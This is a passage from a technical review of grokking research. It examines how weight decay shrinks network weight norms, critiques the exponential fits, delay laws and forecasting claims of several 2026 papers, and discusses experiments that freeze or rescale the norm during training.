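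The second bound follows from the same reasoning as the two-weight example. With n examples, at least m − n directions leave every training output unchanged. The random starting weights have a squared length of about (m − n)ν² in those directions, and only decay reduces it. The test loss cannot be below c until the length in those directions falls to √(c/σ) + ‖θ*‖. The logarithm reflects how long this takes. The 4 in the denominator comes from a conservative approximation, and for small ηλ a number close to 2 is enough.

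The paper's standard experiment uses n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, so the decay time is 10,000 steps. Both loss thresholds are 0.01. For the experiment's random inputs, the bounds give a t₁ below about 1,500 steps and a t₂ above about 12,000. Solving the model directly gives a t₂ of about 23,000, so the guaranteed delay is roughly half the actual one.

The inputs in this experiment are so small that a model which always answers zero has a test loss of only 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. Crossing the threshold therefore shows that the random starting weights have mostly decayed, not that the model has learned the rule. Even the minimum-norm solution only lowers the loss to about 0.0009. The theorem doesn't have this problem, since it allows any ε if there are enough examples, though the number required grows as 1/ε². The paper's experiments on a two-layer ReLU network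 with both layers trained have a similar limitation. The dependence on λ and the other settings resembled the linear case, but the target was the zero function, which weight decay can reach without the data.

According to the bounds, reducing λ lengthens t₂ in proportion to 1/λ and hardly affects t₁, so the delay grows without limit as λ approaches zero. In the experiments, using fewer training examples also lengthened the delay, because the model fitted them sooner. Raising λ shortens the delay and can remove it. In the standard experiment, decay would act as fast as the slowest part of the fitting at λ ≈ 0.005, but the final model would then keep only half of the true signal in the direction that is hardest to fit.

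Smaller starting weights avoid this trade-off. If ν² is small enough, the logarithm in the second bound is no longer positive, so the bound no longer guarantees a delay. If the weights start at exactly zero, they stay at zero in the directions that the training data leave free, and gradient descent goes straight to the minimum-norm solution without weight decay. In this model, the long wait is the time weight decay takes to erase the random starting weights. Starting smaller may not work as well in deep networks, since Boursier and colleagues note that small starting weights can make training slow or leave the network with a poor fit.

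### When the minimum-norm solution is wrong

The single training example used earlier, with inputs (1, 1) and answer 2, fits the rule "double the first number" as well as "add". If doubling were the true rule, the right weights would be (2, 0), but training from (3, −1) would be identical at every step, with the same V. The error on a pair (a, b) would be (d/2 − 1)(a − b). It would reach zero after 0.69 decay times, when d = 2 and the weights are (2, 0), and then grow again as decay moved the weights on to (1, 1).

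Kim's coefficient A is negative in this case, which means the test loss drops below its final value and then rises toward it. The norm curve is the same under both rules, so it isn't enough by itself to tell whether a network is about to generalise. Anyone forecasting from the norm has to assume that the solution with small weights is also the right one, or rely on earlier runs in which it was.

With too few examples, the assumption usually fails. Decay removes everything from the directions the training data leave free, including any part of the true rule that lies there. In Kim's synthetic model, eight examples leave 12 of the 20 relevant directions free, so for a typical rule the minimum-norm solution misses about 60% of the variation in the right answers, however long training lasts. But if the rule lies entirely within the eight directions the examples determine, the final test loss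 is close to zero.

Wrong labels cause a different failure. If the single training example were 1 + 1 = 2.2, the minimum-norm solution would be (1.1, 1.1), and every sum would come out 10% too high. Weak decay doesn't correct this, because the weights stay close to values that fit the wrong label exactly. Xu and colleagues leave regression with noisy labels as an open problem, and warn that a very small λ may prevent generalisation in that setting.

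Whether small weights favour the right rule also depends on how the model turns weights into outputs. In the table experiment of Boursier and colleagues, the weights were the entries of two matrices whose product was the table. Keeping them small favours tables with few underlying patterns, which suited that table. If the weights had been the table's own entries, the minimum-norm solution would have had a zero in every hidden cell. Likewise, if a model of addition modulo 97 had a separate set of weights for each of the 9,409 sums, decay would erase whatever the model had stored for the unseen sums, and the model would never do better than chance on them.

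## Fitting an exponential to the total weight norm

The two-weight model is simple enough that its norm has an exact formula. For a real network, researchers have to measure the norm during training and fit a curve to it. If the network generalises when the norm reaches a certain level, they can use the curve to calculate the delay.

### A norm at which networks generalise

The idea comes from *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues trained a network at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the final losses. In their toy imitation problem, the training loss fell as the fixed norm rose to the usual starting norm, and stayed close to zero above it. The test loss was lowest near the usual starting norm and higher on both sides. A network that starts at twice the usual norm therefore has to shrink to about half its initial norm to reach the region where networks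 generalise.

Liu and colleagues write the shrinkage under pure decay as

‖w(t)‖ ≈ e^(−γt) ‖w₀‖

where γt is ηλt when time is counted in training steps. The toy network had η = 0.0003, so halving its norm should take about 2,300 steps at λ = 1 and 77,000 at λ = 0.03, assuming the decay acts directly on the weights. Both fit within the 100,000 steps of each run.

Each point on the loss curves comes from a network that trained for a long time at one norm, so its weights could settle into the best direction available there. A network under weight decay passes through the same norms without stopping, and the curves don't show what happens to it along the way. In many networks, shrinking the weights without changing their direction leaves the predictions the same, so the direction must also have changed enough by the time the weights reach the critical norm. The formula has no term for direction,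 so it can only work if the change in direction keeps pace with the shrinkage.

### From the decay formula to a delay

The later papers use the squared norm, V, and start the clock at T_mem. Under pure decay,

ln Vₜ = ln V_mem − 2ηλ(t − T_mem)

where V_mem is the value of V at T_mem. Suppose the network generalises when V falls to a threshold V*. Setting Vₜ equal to V* and solving for the time gives the delay law:

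T_grok − T_mem = ln(V_mem/V*) / (2ηλ)

This is the formula from *Omnigrok* in different notation, because squaring the norm doubles both the logarithm and the rate. It depends on several assumptions:

- After T_mem, the gradient steps have a negligible effect on V.
- Decay acts on every weight that counts toward V, and η and λ stay constant.
- V can fall well below V* before it levels off.
- The network generalises when V crosses V*, and V* is known from somewhere other than the run in question.

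If V levels off at a floor V∞ that is not far below V*, the law needs a correction:

T_grok − T_mem = ln[(V_mem − V∞)/(V* − V∞)] / (2ηλ)

The closer V* is to the floor, the longer the delay, and V never quite reaches the floor. This causes a problem for the forecasting method of Khanh and colleagues, which uses the fitted floor as V* in the uncorrected law. At the predicted time, the fitted curve is still at 2V∞ − V∞²/V_mem, or nearly twice the floor. In effect, the method assumes that networks generalise at about twice the final squared norm. This doesn't follow from the theory, though it may be roughly true of some networks.

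The assumption about gradients is the most doubtful. Truong and colleagues require the length of the gradient to be less than ηλ times the length of the weight vector, and they report about 0.05 for the first and 0.1 for the second at T_mem. In plain gradient descent, the gradient step would then be about a two-thousandth as long as the decay step. But they trained with AdamW, whose steps don't shrink with the gradient. With 220,000 weights and the usual momentum, even gradients that were pure noise would produce steps about 0.11 long, which is about as long as the decay step. They acknowledge that AdamW breaks their condition, so they measure the rate at which V falls and divide it by 2ηλ to get a correction factor, κ, which would be 1 under pure decay.

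### The norm before memorisation

The formula in *Omnigrok* starts from the initial norm, but the norm doesn't always fall right away. On a toy addition task, Liu and colleagues found that it rose far above its initial value while the network fitted the training data, then dropped below that value when the network generalised. An exponential decline can't describe the rise, so any fit has to begin after the peak.

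Their explanation of the rise also makes a fixed threshold less plausible. They argue that the critical norm depends on how the network represents the numbers. With a poor representation, the later layers have to sort on the order of p² separate cases, where p is the modulus, which takes large weights. With a good one, there are only about p cases. If so, the critical norm that V has to reach falls as the representation improves.

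Both later papers begin their fits at or shortly after T_mem, which may not be when V peaks. In nine of the ten runs that Khanh and colleagues list, the network memorised its data at step 800, with V around 3,880. In the tenth, it did so at step 1,200, with V at 2,256. At the rate they fitted after memorisation, V would fall from 3,880 to about 2,200 in 400 steps, so in the tenth run it had probably been falling along much the same curve well before T_mem. They take this run as support for the law, since a smaller V_mem should mean a shorter delay. The run also suggests that the decline doesn't begin because the network has finished memorising.

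The size of V_mem is another reason to doubt that it measures memorisation. In the runs of Truong and colleagues, it rose almost in proportion to the modulus p, from about 7,300 at p = 53 to 14,100 at p = 113. These values are close to 128p, and each of the p symbols has an embedding with 128 entries. PyTorch, the software library they used, draws these entries at random by default, with a mean square of 1, so the embeddings alone would contribute about 128p at the start of training. If they kept the default, most of V_mem is left over from the random starting embeddings.

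Two comparisons in the same paper fit this reading. Adding a second layer nearly doubled the number of weights but left V_mem at about 12,500. Another two-layer network, with normalisation layers, biases and a different initialisation scheme, had a V_mem of only about 2,600.

### Two papers, two rates

In March 2026, Khanh and colleagues fitted V = Aρᵗ + C, where C is a floor, between T_mem and T_grok. R², the share of the variation in V that the curve accounts for, was between 0.9987 and 0.9996 in their ten listed runs. V approached the floor at a rate of 0.0014 per step. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, they describe this rate as 1.41ηλ and conclude that AdamW speeds up the contraction by 41%.

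That comparison uses the wrong baseline, because pure decay shrinks the norm at the rate ηλ but V at 2ηλ. The measured rate is therefore 0.70 of what pure decay would give, so AdamW's gradient steps slowed the decline.

The paper's proofs contain the correct factor. One of them derives a rate of almost exactly 2ηλ for V on the zero-loss set, then loosens it to ηλ to get a simpler bound. An appendix gives the AdamW rate as about 2ηλ plus a contribution that cannot be negative. It then estimates this contribution as 0.0004 by subtracting ηλ from the measured rate, but subtracting 2ηλ would have given −0.0006. The paper's advice that switching from plain gradient descent to AdamW shortens the predicted delay by about 41% depends on the same mistake.

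In May 2026, the same group (Truong and colleagues) used the right baseline but a different curve. They fitted a straight line to ln V between T_mem and T_grok, which amounts to an exponential with no floor. For one-layer transformers, the median R² was 0.97 and the median κ was 0.24. These medians cover 39 runs selected for an R² above 0.9, so the median R² had to be above 0.9. One of their figures also includes the poorer fits, for a total of 57 runs, which suggests that the selection removed about a third.

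They also refitted some runs with a floor. The table gives each fitted rate as a fraction of 2ηλ.

| Network and task | Source | No floor | With a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, addition | Khanh and colleagues | not reported | 0.70 |
| One-layer transformer, multiplication | Khanh and colleagues | not reported | 0.78 to 0.90 |
| One-layer transformer, addition | Truong and colleagues | 0.30 | 0.55 |
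| Two-layer transformer, addition | Truong and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Network without attention, addition | Truong and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.86 |

Much of the disagreement between the papers therefore comes from leaving the floor out of the fit. The network without attention has the lowest rate in the table when the fit omits the floor, and one of the highest when the fit includes it. In the two-layer transformer, adding a floor also reduced the relative spread of the rates across runs from 15% to 6%.

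For one-layer transformers learning addition, a gap remains between 0.70 and 0.55. The March runs used half the sums for training, in batches of 512, and took about 1,000 steps to get from T_mem to T_grok. The standard May runs used 40% of the sums, in a single batch, and took about 2,800 steps. Any of these differences could affect the fitted rate, and neither paper separates their effects.

The March paper also overstates how well its curve fits. It reports an R² above 0.999 for all 293 runs, but three of the ten listed runs are slightly below that, and the multiplication runs average 0.992. Some of the 293 never grokked, so they have no interval between T_mem and T_grok over which to fit the curve.

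### How a missing floor lowers the fitted rate

The two-weight model shows how large this effect can be. From the starting point used earlier, its squared norm is V = 2 + 8e^(−2ηλt), so the excess over the floor of 2 decays at a rate of exactly 2ηλ. Over one decay time, V falls from 10 to 3.08 and ln V falls by 1.18. Without a floor, ln V would have fallen by 2, so a line through the two endpoints gives only 0.59 of the true rate. After two decay times, V is 2.15 and ln V has fallen by 1.54 instead of 4, so a line through the endpoints gives 0.38 of the true rate.

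Fitting a line by least squares to the whole curve gives almost the same results, 0.59 and 0.37. These lines look like good fits, with an R² of 0.99 over one decay time and 0.92 over two. Both would have passed the selection threshold of 0.9, even though one gets the rate wrong by a factor of nearly three.

Truong and colleagues recognise this bias, but they also offer an argument for fitting ln V without a floor. The argument requires the final norm to be small compared with the current norm, and they say the ratio of final to current norm is at most 0.2 throughout the decline. But 0.2 is the ratio's smallest value, at T_mem. The ratio rises as the network's norm falls, reaching about 0.45 when test accuracy passes 50% and approaching 1 at the end, so the argument is weakest in the part of the curve where the network generalises.

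Even with a floor, every rate in the table is below 2ηλ. Writing pₜ for the amount that the gradient step adds to V helps to explain why:

Vₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)Vₜ + pₜ

If pₜ is constant, the norm has a floor, and the excess over it shrinks at the full rate, 2ηλ. If pₜ is a fixed fraction q of V, there is no floor, and V shrinks at the slower rate 2ηλ − q. A mixture of the two produces both a floor and a slower decline. Taken literally, a κ of 0.24 with no floor would mean that the gradient steps put back 76% of what decay removes from V. The refits suggest that the gradients are far from negligible and that the fitted curve also has the wrong shape.

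Gradient steps should push the weights outward, because larger weights usually keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after a network has fitted its training data. This contradicts both papers' argument that AdamW's gradient steps can only speed up the contraction. The May paper repeats the argument in an appendix, although every rate it fits using an exponential with a floor is below the rate of pure decay.

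The push may also change while the network is learning. A network that replaces a memorised solution with a general rule may need smaller weights to fit the same data, which would lower the floor. Different layers can also have different floors, as Truong and colleagues note. A single exponential fitted to the total weight norm would then be an average over several curves, and its rate may not describe any of them.

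### What a good fit cannot show

Many smooth declines look exponential over a short stretch. If V fell linearly from 10 to 3, a straight line fitted to ln V would still have an R² of about 0.98, slightly above the median that Truong and colleagues report.

An exponential with an adjustable floor, C, is even harder to rule out, because with a very slow rate and a large negative C it can come as close as you like to a straight-line decline in V. The March fits may also be based on very few measurements. Khanh and colleagues seem to have checked accuracy every 200 steps. If they recorded V at the same interval, a delay of 1,000 steps provides only six points for fitting a curve with three adjustable parameters.

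The quality of the fit also depends on the window. Truong and colleagues trained 29 two-layer transformers that grokked, nine of which took until step 27,840 on average to reach 99% test accuracy. For these nine, a straight line fitted to ln V from T_mem to T_grok had a median R² of 0.14. V kept falling after test accuracy passed 95%, reached about 420, and then rose to between two and five times that level. When they ended the window shortly before the 95% mark, R² was above 0.94 in all 29 runs. The shorter window is sensible for measuring the decline, but they adopted it after seeing the longer one fail. If the delay ends at 99%, the shorter window also leaves out most of it in the nine slow runs.

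How the fitted rate changes with the training settings is better evidence than R². In the May runs, κ stayed between 0.19 and 0.27 as λ varied from 0.1 to 1, although it was 0.51 at λ = 2. So the rate was roughly proportional to ηλ over a tenfold range of λ. This is good evidence that weight decay drives the fall in V, since there is no obvious reason why a decline with another cause would scale with λ.

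The exponential fit is much weaker evidence about generalisation, because V also falls in networks that are not generalising. In the ten runs of Khanh and colleagues at λ = 0.01, none of which grokked, V still fell by 19% on average, from about 14,700 to 11,900. Pure decay over the 15,000 steps would have reduced it by 26%. We cannot tell from the shape of the curve whether these networks would eventually have generalised, or at what value of V.

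## Does the fitted norm curve predict when generalisation comes?

If the delay law is right, changing the weight decay should change the delay by a known amount. In their March 2026 paper, Khanh and colleagues tried eight values of λ on addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten runs at each value. For each λ they computed a normalised delay,

λ(T_grok − T_mem) / ln(V_mem/V_post)

where V_post is the squared norm after the network has generalised. This divides out everything that the law says should matter, so the result should be the same at every λ. Under pure decay it would be 1/(2η), or 500.

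| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean T_grok (steps) | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Normalised delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 1.94 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 2.37 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2.40 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2.28 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | about 0 | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

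Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, the normalised delay falls by about 30%. Khanh and colleagues still prefer the full formula to plain 1/λ scaling, because T_grok is only six times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1, whereas 1/λ scaling would make it ten times as long. But T_grok includes the time the network takes to fit its training data. Multiplying the last two columns and dividing by λ gives average delays of about 12,100, 4,200, 2,100 and 1,000 steps, so the delay alone is about twelve times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.

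In units of the decay time, these four delays are 1.2, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. Their relative spread is about 11%, compared with 17% for the normalised delays, so including the norm ratio makes the prediction slightly worse. The logarithm of the ratio rises from 1.94 at λ = 0.1 to 2.28 at λ = 1, although the March paper describes it as compressed by stronger decay. The law therefore predicts a delay 8.5 times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1. The measured factor is 12, which is closer to the 10 that λ alone would give.

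The law fails at λ = 2. V_mem and V_post are both about 600, so the law predicts no delay, but the three runs that grokked took about 43,700 steps on average. The table gives no T_mem for these runs, so they may have spent some of that time fitting the training data.

V_mem also seems to depend on how often the program checks accuracy. At λ = 1, it averages 2,648 in this sweep but 3,716 in the ten runs with the same settings that Khanh and colleagues list separately. The averages in the sweep suggest that the program checked accuracy every 500 steps there instead of every 200. V falls by about a quarter every 200 steps at this stage, so a later check gives a smaller V_mem.

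The learning rate gives a less regular result. With λ = 1, cutting η from 0.002 to 0.0001 raised T_grok from 840 steps to about 100,000, a factor of 119 rather than the predicted 20. Khanh and colleagues report that a straight line fits T_grok against 1/η with an R² of 0.92, but that line gives negative grokking times at the two highest learning rates. They also tried nine combinations of η and λ. T_grok multiplied by ηλ should have been roughly constant across them, but its standard deviation was 2.7 times its mean.

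Two months later, Truong and colleagues got a much cleaner result over the same range of learning rates. The delay scaled as 1/η to the power 1.02 ± 0.08 and as 1/λ to the power 1.26 ± 0.21. The March figures give a power of about 1.7 for 1/η. The two sets of runs also differ in batch size and in the share of sums used for training, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

### Forecasts for runs with the same settings

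Khanh and colleagues tested their forecasting method on the ten listed runs and 50 new ones, all with the same η, λ and modulus. The input in the new runs had an extra symbol for the equals sign. V_mem was about 5,600 in these runs and about 3,700 in the first ten, and Khanh and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra symbol's embedding. Across all 60 runs, the forecasts were wrong by 34.6% on average, and 57 of them were too long. The delay varied by about 19% from seed to seed, so always guessing the average delay would have given an error of only about 15%.

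The ten listed runs show the same problem in more detail. Their predicted delays are off by 31% on average, even though they use each run's final norm, which is not known at T_mem. Predicting each delay as the average of the other nine gives an average error of 13%. The run with the longest delay, 1,400 steps, has a predicted delay of 1,291, while the three runs with the shortest delay, 800 steps, have predicted delays of 1,368, 1,223 and 1,203. Ten runs timed to the nearest 200 steps are limited evidence, but they give no sign that the norm curve predicts which runs will grok early.

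The March paper's main evidence that the norm ratio matters comes from varying the modulus. Across 49 runs with seven moduli between 53 and 127, the measured and predicted delays had a correlation of 0.91. But the measured delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585 over this range, and more than half of that fall is due to T_mem rising from 250 to 1,086 steps. A later T_mem shortens the delay by definition, and it also lowers V_mem because decay has had longer to act. If you move T_mem later along a single exponential curve, the measured and predicted delays shrink by the same number of steps, whatever makes the network generalise, so some of the correlation is built into the definitions.

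The predictions also vary too little, falling by a factor of about 1.7 (from 1,679 to 1,004 steps) while the measured delay falls by a factor of 3.6. According to the caption, they use the fitted rate, about 0.00145 per step, but the printed values match a rate of 0.002, which is 2ηλ. With the fitted rate, the prediction for modulus 97 would be about 1,820 steps, nearly twice the measured 950.

Multiplication modulo 97 is a harder test, because only the task changes while the network, modulus and settings stay the same. The delay was 3,320 steps, about 3.5 times as long as for addition. Khanh and colleagues attribute this to a larger norm ratio, but the logarithm of the ratio is only 21% larger (3.20 compared with 2.64) and V falls slightly faster, so the law leaves most of the difference unexplained.

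### Forecasts for new settings

Truong and colleagues ran a better test, forecasting the delay at settings they had not used for calibration. From ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and modulus 97, they took two constants. One was κ = 0.252, the rate at which V falls as a fraction of 2ηλ. The other was V* = 2,501, the median V when test accuracy first reached 50%. Their forecast for any other run is

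T_grok − T_mem ≈ ln(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

which needs only one measurement from the new run, V_mem.

For 26 one-layer transformers with other values of η and λ, the formula's predictions were off by 17.7% on average, though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Grokking times at the calibration setting varied by about 20% between seeds, so even a perfect formula would be off by about 16% on average. This is the best evidence so far that the formula predicts when grokking happens.

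The error rose to 18.0% when they added eight runs of a network without attention. Four of the ten calibration runs also used a network without attention, so this didn't test the formula on a new architecture. Adding twelve runs with other moduli raised the error to 23.3%. They describe this as performance across tasks, but the task in all twelve runs was still addition. Each figure also includes the earlier runs, so it understates the error on the new ones. Working back from the averages, the error on the twelve runs with other moduli was about 38%. At modulus 53 it was 67%.

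Truong and colleagues did not derive V* from the theory. They measured the norm that some networks had when they generalised, then used it as the threshold for other networks. They could have set a threshold in the same way for any other quantity that changes steadily during training, so accurate forecasts don't show that reaching V* makes a network generalise.

The forecasts also depend very little on the norm. With V_mem at 11,800, the measured value for the one-layer transformer, the formula gives 3.1 decay times. Doubling V_mem would make that 45% longer. Nearly all of the 41-fold range must therefore come from the factor 1/(ηλ). Forecasting three decay times for every run, without measuring the norm, would probably have worked almost as well.

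Their other results support the same conclusion. In separate fits, η and λ accounted for 98% and 99% of the variation in the delay, but the logarithm of the norm ratio accounted for only 8% (R² = 0.08). That could partly be because the ratio didn't vary much. They report that V*/V_mem is fairly stable for one-layer transformers, with a relative spread of 14% across 15 settings. But if V* is always about the same fraction of V_mem, the logarithm is nearly constant and the norm drops out of the formula. Replacing V* with each run's own final norm, which uses more information about the run, raised the error to between 33% and 37%.

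Using the norm seems to move the forecast in the wrong direction when the modulus changes. V_mem was about 7,300 at modulus 53, so the formula gives 2.1 decay times there, compared with 3.1 at modulus 97. But in the March runs, the delay at modulus 53 was about twice as long as at modulus 97.

A fixed V* also conflicts with later measurements from the same group. In a June 2026 paper, Khanh and colleagues measured the critical norm, which is the total norm at T_grok, in a small network without attention. It was about 63 at λ = 0.3, 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3, so V fell from about 4,000 to 2,400. The critical norm also rose with the modulus, from 42 at modulus 29 to 67 at modulus 97. Changes of this size would affect the forecast only moderately because V* is inside a logarithm, so accurate forecasts are weak evidence that V* is constant.

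### Timing results from other groups

Work from outside this group supports the scaling claim. Kim found a slope of 1.01 on addition modulo 17 across 27 settings, which combined three values each of η, λ and the momentum β and used the same starting weights and training set. The decay time for Kim's optimiser, (1 − β)/(ηλ), ranged from about 170 to 10,000 steps. Kim measured the time to the first step at 90% test accuracy, without subtracting T_mem.

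Kim also predicted how fast the test loss would approach its final value in one of these runs. The prediction, which used no constants fitted to the data, was 0.00060 per step, and the measured rate was 0.00045. This 25% error is small for a theory whose exact results apply only to linear models. However, the theory allows two rates depending on the task, one twice the other, and this comparison uses the slower one.

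*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) covered far more settings. They trained 7,560 small ReLU networks on addition modulo 23, one for each point on an 84 × 90 grid of learning rates η and weight decay coefficients λ. Each network trained for 24,000 steps. Among the runs that eventually reached 90% test accuracy, the step at which accuracy first reached 10% was roughly proportional to 1/(ηλ). They repeated the experiment with 1,890 one-block transformers on a 42 × 45 grid, and the step at which accuracy first reached 80% scaled the same way.

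The two thresholds measure different things. Guessing gets about 4% of sums modulo 23 right, so 10% accuracy marks the start of generalisation at best. Pracher and colleagues chose 80% for the transformers because early crossings of 10% often reversed. In both experiments they compared the points with a line of the predicted slope instead of fitting one, so the grids don't give a fitted slope to compare with Kim's 1.01. The grids do show the scaling over a wide range of settings, in networks trained with a different loss and a different kind of weight decay from those used for the March and May transformers.

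### Why several mechanisms give the same scaling

Suppose that some quantity x would stop changing once the network had fitted its training data, if there were no weight decay. With weak decay, it moves by a small amount at each step, in proportion to ηλ:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ηλF(xₜ)

Here F describes how the movement depends on the current value of x. Now measure time in decay times, s = ηλt. For small steps, the equation becomes

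dx/ds = F(x)

which contains neither η nor λ. If the network generalises when x reaches a certain level, it does so after a fixed number of decay times, c, and the delay is c/(ηλ).

This works for almost any F. The quantity x could be the squared norm, for which pure decay gives F(V) = −2V. It could also be the component of the weights that affects only unseen examples, as in Kim's theory. In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, x is the strength of the features that the task needs, and it grows after the network has fitted its data. All three accounts predict a slope of 1 when you plot the delay against the decay time on logarithmic axes, so you can't tell from that slope which is right.

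Xu and colleagues proved that ridge regression, which doesn't learn new features, has the same scaling. Pracher and colleagues cite that proof and Kim's linear theory, and say that timing of this kind can't distinguish a network that is learning features from one whose features are fixed. Their grids therefore don't show that feature learning causes the delay.

The slope rules out a process whose speed doesn't depend on weight decay, because such a process would not slow down tenfold when λ fell to a tenth. So where the scaling holds, weight decay is driving the slow process that delays generalisation, even if that process is unrelated to the total norm.

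The accounts could differ in the number of decay times, c. It was about one in the March transformers, nearly three in the May ones, about six in Kim's main run and about ten in the network of Nanda and Lieberum. These figures use different accuracy thresholds, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold range. Under pure decay, the norm account gives c = ½ ln(V_mem/V*), which can match any one of these numbers if V* is free to vary. To explain c, a theory would need to predict V* before anyone had seen the network generalise.

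### The amount of training data

The delay law has no term for training set size. More data could change the delay by changing V_mem or V*, but V* seems to stay almost the same. In the June paper, the critical norm for addition modulo 59 was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether the network trained on 30% of the sums or 65%. If V_mem doesn't change much either, the law predicts about the same delay in both cases.

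The measured time to generalise can depend heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the data made generalisation take 40 to 50% longer on a task where the network had barely enough examples. With the constants that Truong and colleagues fitted, the squared norm V_mem would have to double to lengthen the delay that much. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but removing 1% of the data seems unlikely to double the squared norm.

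Other theories have a similar gap. Kim says the theory gives no quantitative law for the size of the training set. In it, the number of examples affects how many directions the data leave free and how large the weights in those directions start out, but not how fast they shrink. The lower bound of Xu and colleagues also has the number of examples inside a logarithm. A small change in the amount of data can't change a logarithm much unless the number inside it is close to 1. Near the minimum amount of data, something else probably slows the network down, perhaps the time it takes to find a general rule from so few examples.

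This limits the use of a forecast calibrated on one training set. The 26 runs in the main May test all used 40% of the sums. Changing that share while keeping η and λ fixed would test the norm much better, because 1/(ηλ) could no longer account for most of the variation in when runs generalise.

### When λ is too small or too large

The law predicts that the delay grows as λ approaches zero, but it gives no value of λ below which grokking stops. The failures at small λ fit this, because the March runs ended long before 1.2 decay times had passed, which would take 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and 1.2 million at λ = 0.001. Truong and colleagues also saw no grokking within 50,000 steps at λ = 0.01, but their own formula gives roughly 300,000 steps if V_mem is 11,800.

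Both papers describe small λ as a separate regime with too little decay for grokking, but a simpler explanation is that the runs were too short. In the grids of Pracher and colleagues, the boundary between networks that only memorised and networks that grokked follows η ∝ 1/λ where decay is weak. This means ηλ is constant along the boundary, so every run there lasts the same number of decay times. Longer training should move the boundary toward smaller λ.

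At the other end, strong decay can stop the network from fitting its training data, so there is no delay to predict. This probably happened in the March runs at λ = 5, for which the table lists no V_mem. Pracher and colleagues also describe a second, lower limit. Between the two limits, a network can fit its training data but never generalises. In their theory, the delay grows as λ approaches the lower limit, instead of continuing to shrink as 1/λ. They fitted both limits to the observed grid, so the match with the grid is not an independent test. But this predicted slowdown resembles the March result, in which the few networks that grokked at λ = 2 took about 20 times as long as those at λ = 1.

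The upper limit also depends on the network. In June, Khanh and colleagues trained their attention-free network at λ = 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and stronger decay made it grok sooner across that range. The March transformer was already unreliable at λ = 2. Someone using the delay law to choose λ would need to know the limit for their own network, and the law doesn't provide it.

### Two results for sparse parity

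In sparse parity, the input is a string of n bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones in k hidden positions is odd or even. A network has to find those positions, and the sines and cosines that solve modular addition don't help it do so.

In March, Khanh and colleagues trained a two-layer network on strings of 20, 30 and 40 bits with three hidden positions. In all 15 runs, the network generalised no later than it fitted the training data. With 40 bits, it generalised about 120 steps earlier on average. The squared norm then rose to between 1.6 and 2 times its value at T_mem. Khanh and colleagues count the lack of delay as a successful prediction, because their theorem rules out a delay when the norm at T_mem is no higher than the final norm. In May, Truong and colleagues also found no delay in three runs with 20 bits, but more cautiously call this a consistency check.

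In June, the group reported that sparse parity does grok. Khanh and colleagues found that changing the learning rate fourfold changed the grokking time by about a factor of four but the critical norm by only about 3%. Stronger weight decay lowered the critical norm, as it did with modular addition.

The most likely explanation for the disagreement is the amount of training data. The May runs used 2,048 training examples, and there are only 1,140 ways to choose three positions out of 20. With that much data, a network may find the rule before it has had time to memorise the examples. The March paper mentions abundant data when it explains the missing delay. If this is right, whether sparse parity shows a delay depends on how many examples the network gets.

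It also makes the March result weak support for the theorem. If a network has already generalised by T_mem, there is no delay, however its norm changes afterwards. A stronger test would use a network that has memorised its training data but still fails on unseen examples, and whose norm is already at or below its final value. According to the theorem, such a network can't generalise later.

In the June runs, the critical norm on sparse parity also drifted with the amount of training data, unlike on modular addition. Khanh and colleagues suggest this is because many solutions, with a range of norms, generalise on sparse parity, whereas modular addition has nearly one solution at a particular scale. They have not tested this explanation. If the critical norm does depend on the amount of data, a V* measured on one sparse-parity training set would be the wrong threshold for one of a different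 size, even with the same network, η and λ.

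## Experiments that hold or change the weight norm

An ordinary training run can't show whether a falling weight norm makes the network generalise. The network may instead learn the general rule first, and its norm may then fall because the rule needs smaller weights than a table of memorised answers. Or weight decay may cause both changes separately. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to hold or change the norm directly and test whether the network generalises at a different time.

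### Training at a constant norm

In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 while holding its weight norm constant. They started with weights 0.8 times the usual size and rescaled all the weights after every step. Training and test accuracy then rose together, with almost none of the usual delay between them.

So this network generalised without any fall in its norm. But Liu and colleagues both shrank the starting weights and held the norm constant, so the experiment doesn't show which change removed the delay. Their accuracy curves also cover only a single, low norm.

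### Freezing the norm at memorisation

In May 2026, Truong and colleagues held the norm high. They trained one-layer transformers on sums modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and intervened at T_mem. In three runs, they rescaled the weights after every later step to keep V at its T_mem value. In three others, they set λ to zero, and V grew. None of the six generalised within 30,000 steps, and their test accuracy stayed at chance. All three control runs generalised after about 2,000 to 4,000 steps.

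The experiment by Truong and colleagues supports the claim that either intervention makes the wait at least seven times as long. This is weaker than their conclusion that grokking requires weight decay to bring the norm down. Power and colleagues' division run without weight decay showed little sign of generalising before step 100,000, but it eventually did. With a limit of 30,000 steps, it would have looked like a network that never groks.

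The frozen networks' weight vectors had also hardly changed direction, ending training about 13 degrees from where they had pointed at T_mem. Those of the networks without weight decay ended about 10 degrees away, while those of the networks that generalised had turned by about 47 degrees when they did so. Both interventions therefore slowed the turning of the weight vector as well as stopping the fall in norm, and either effect could explain why the networks failed to generalise.

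### Holding the norm at several levels

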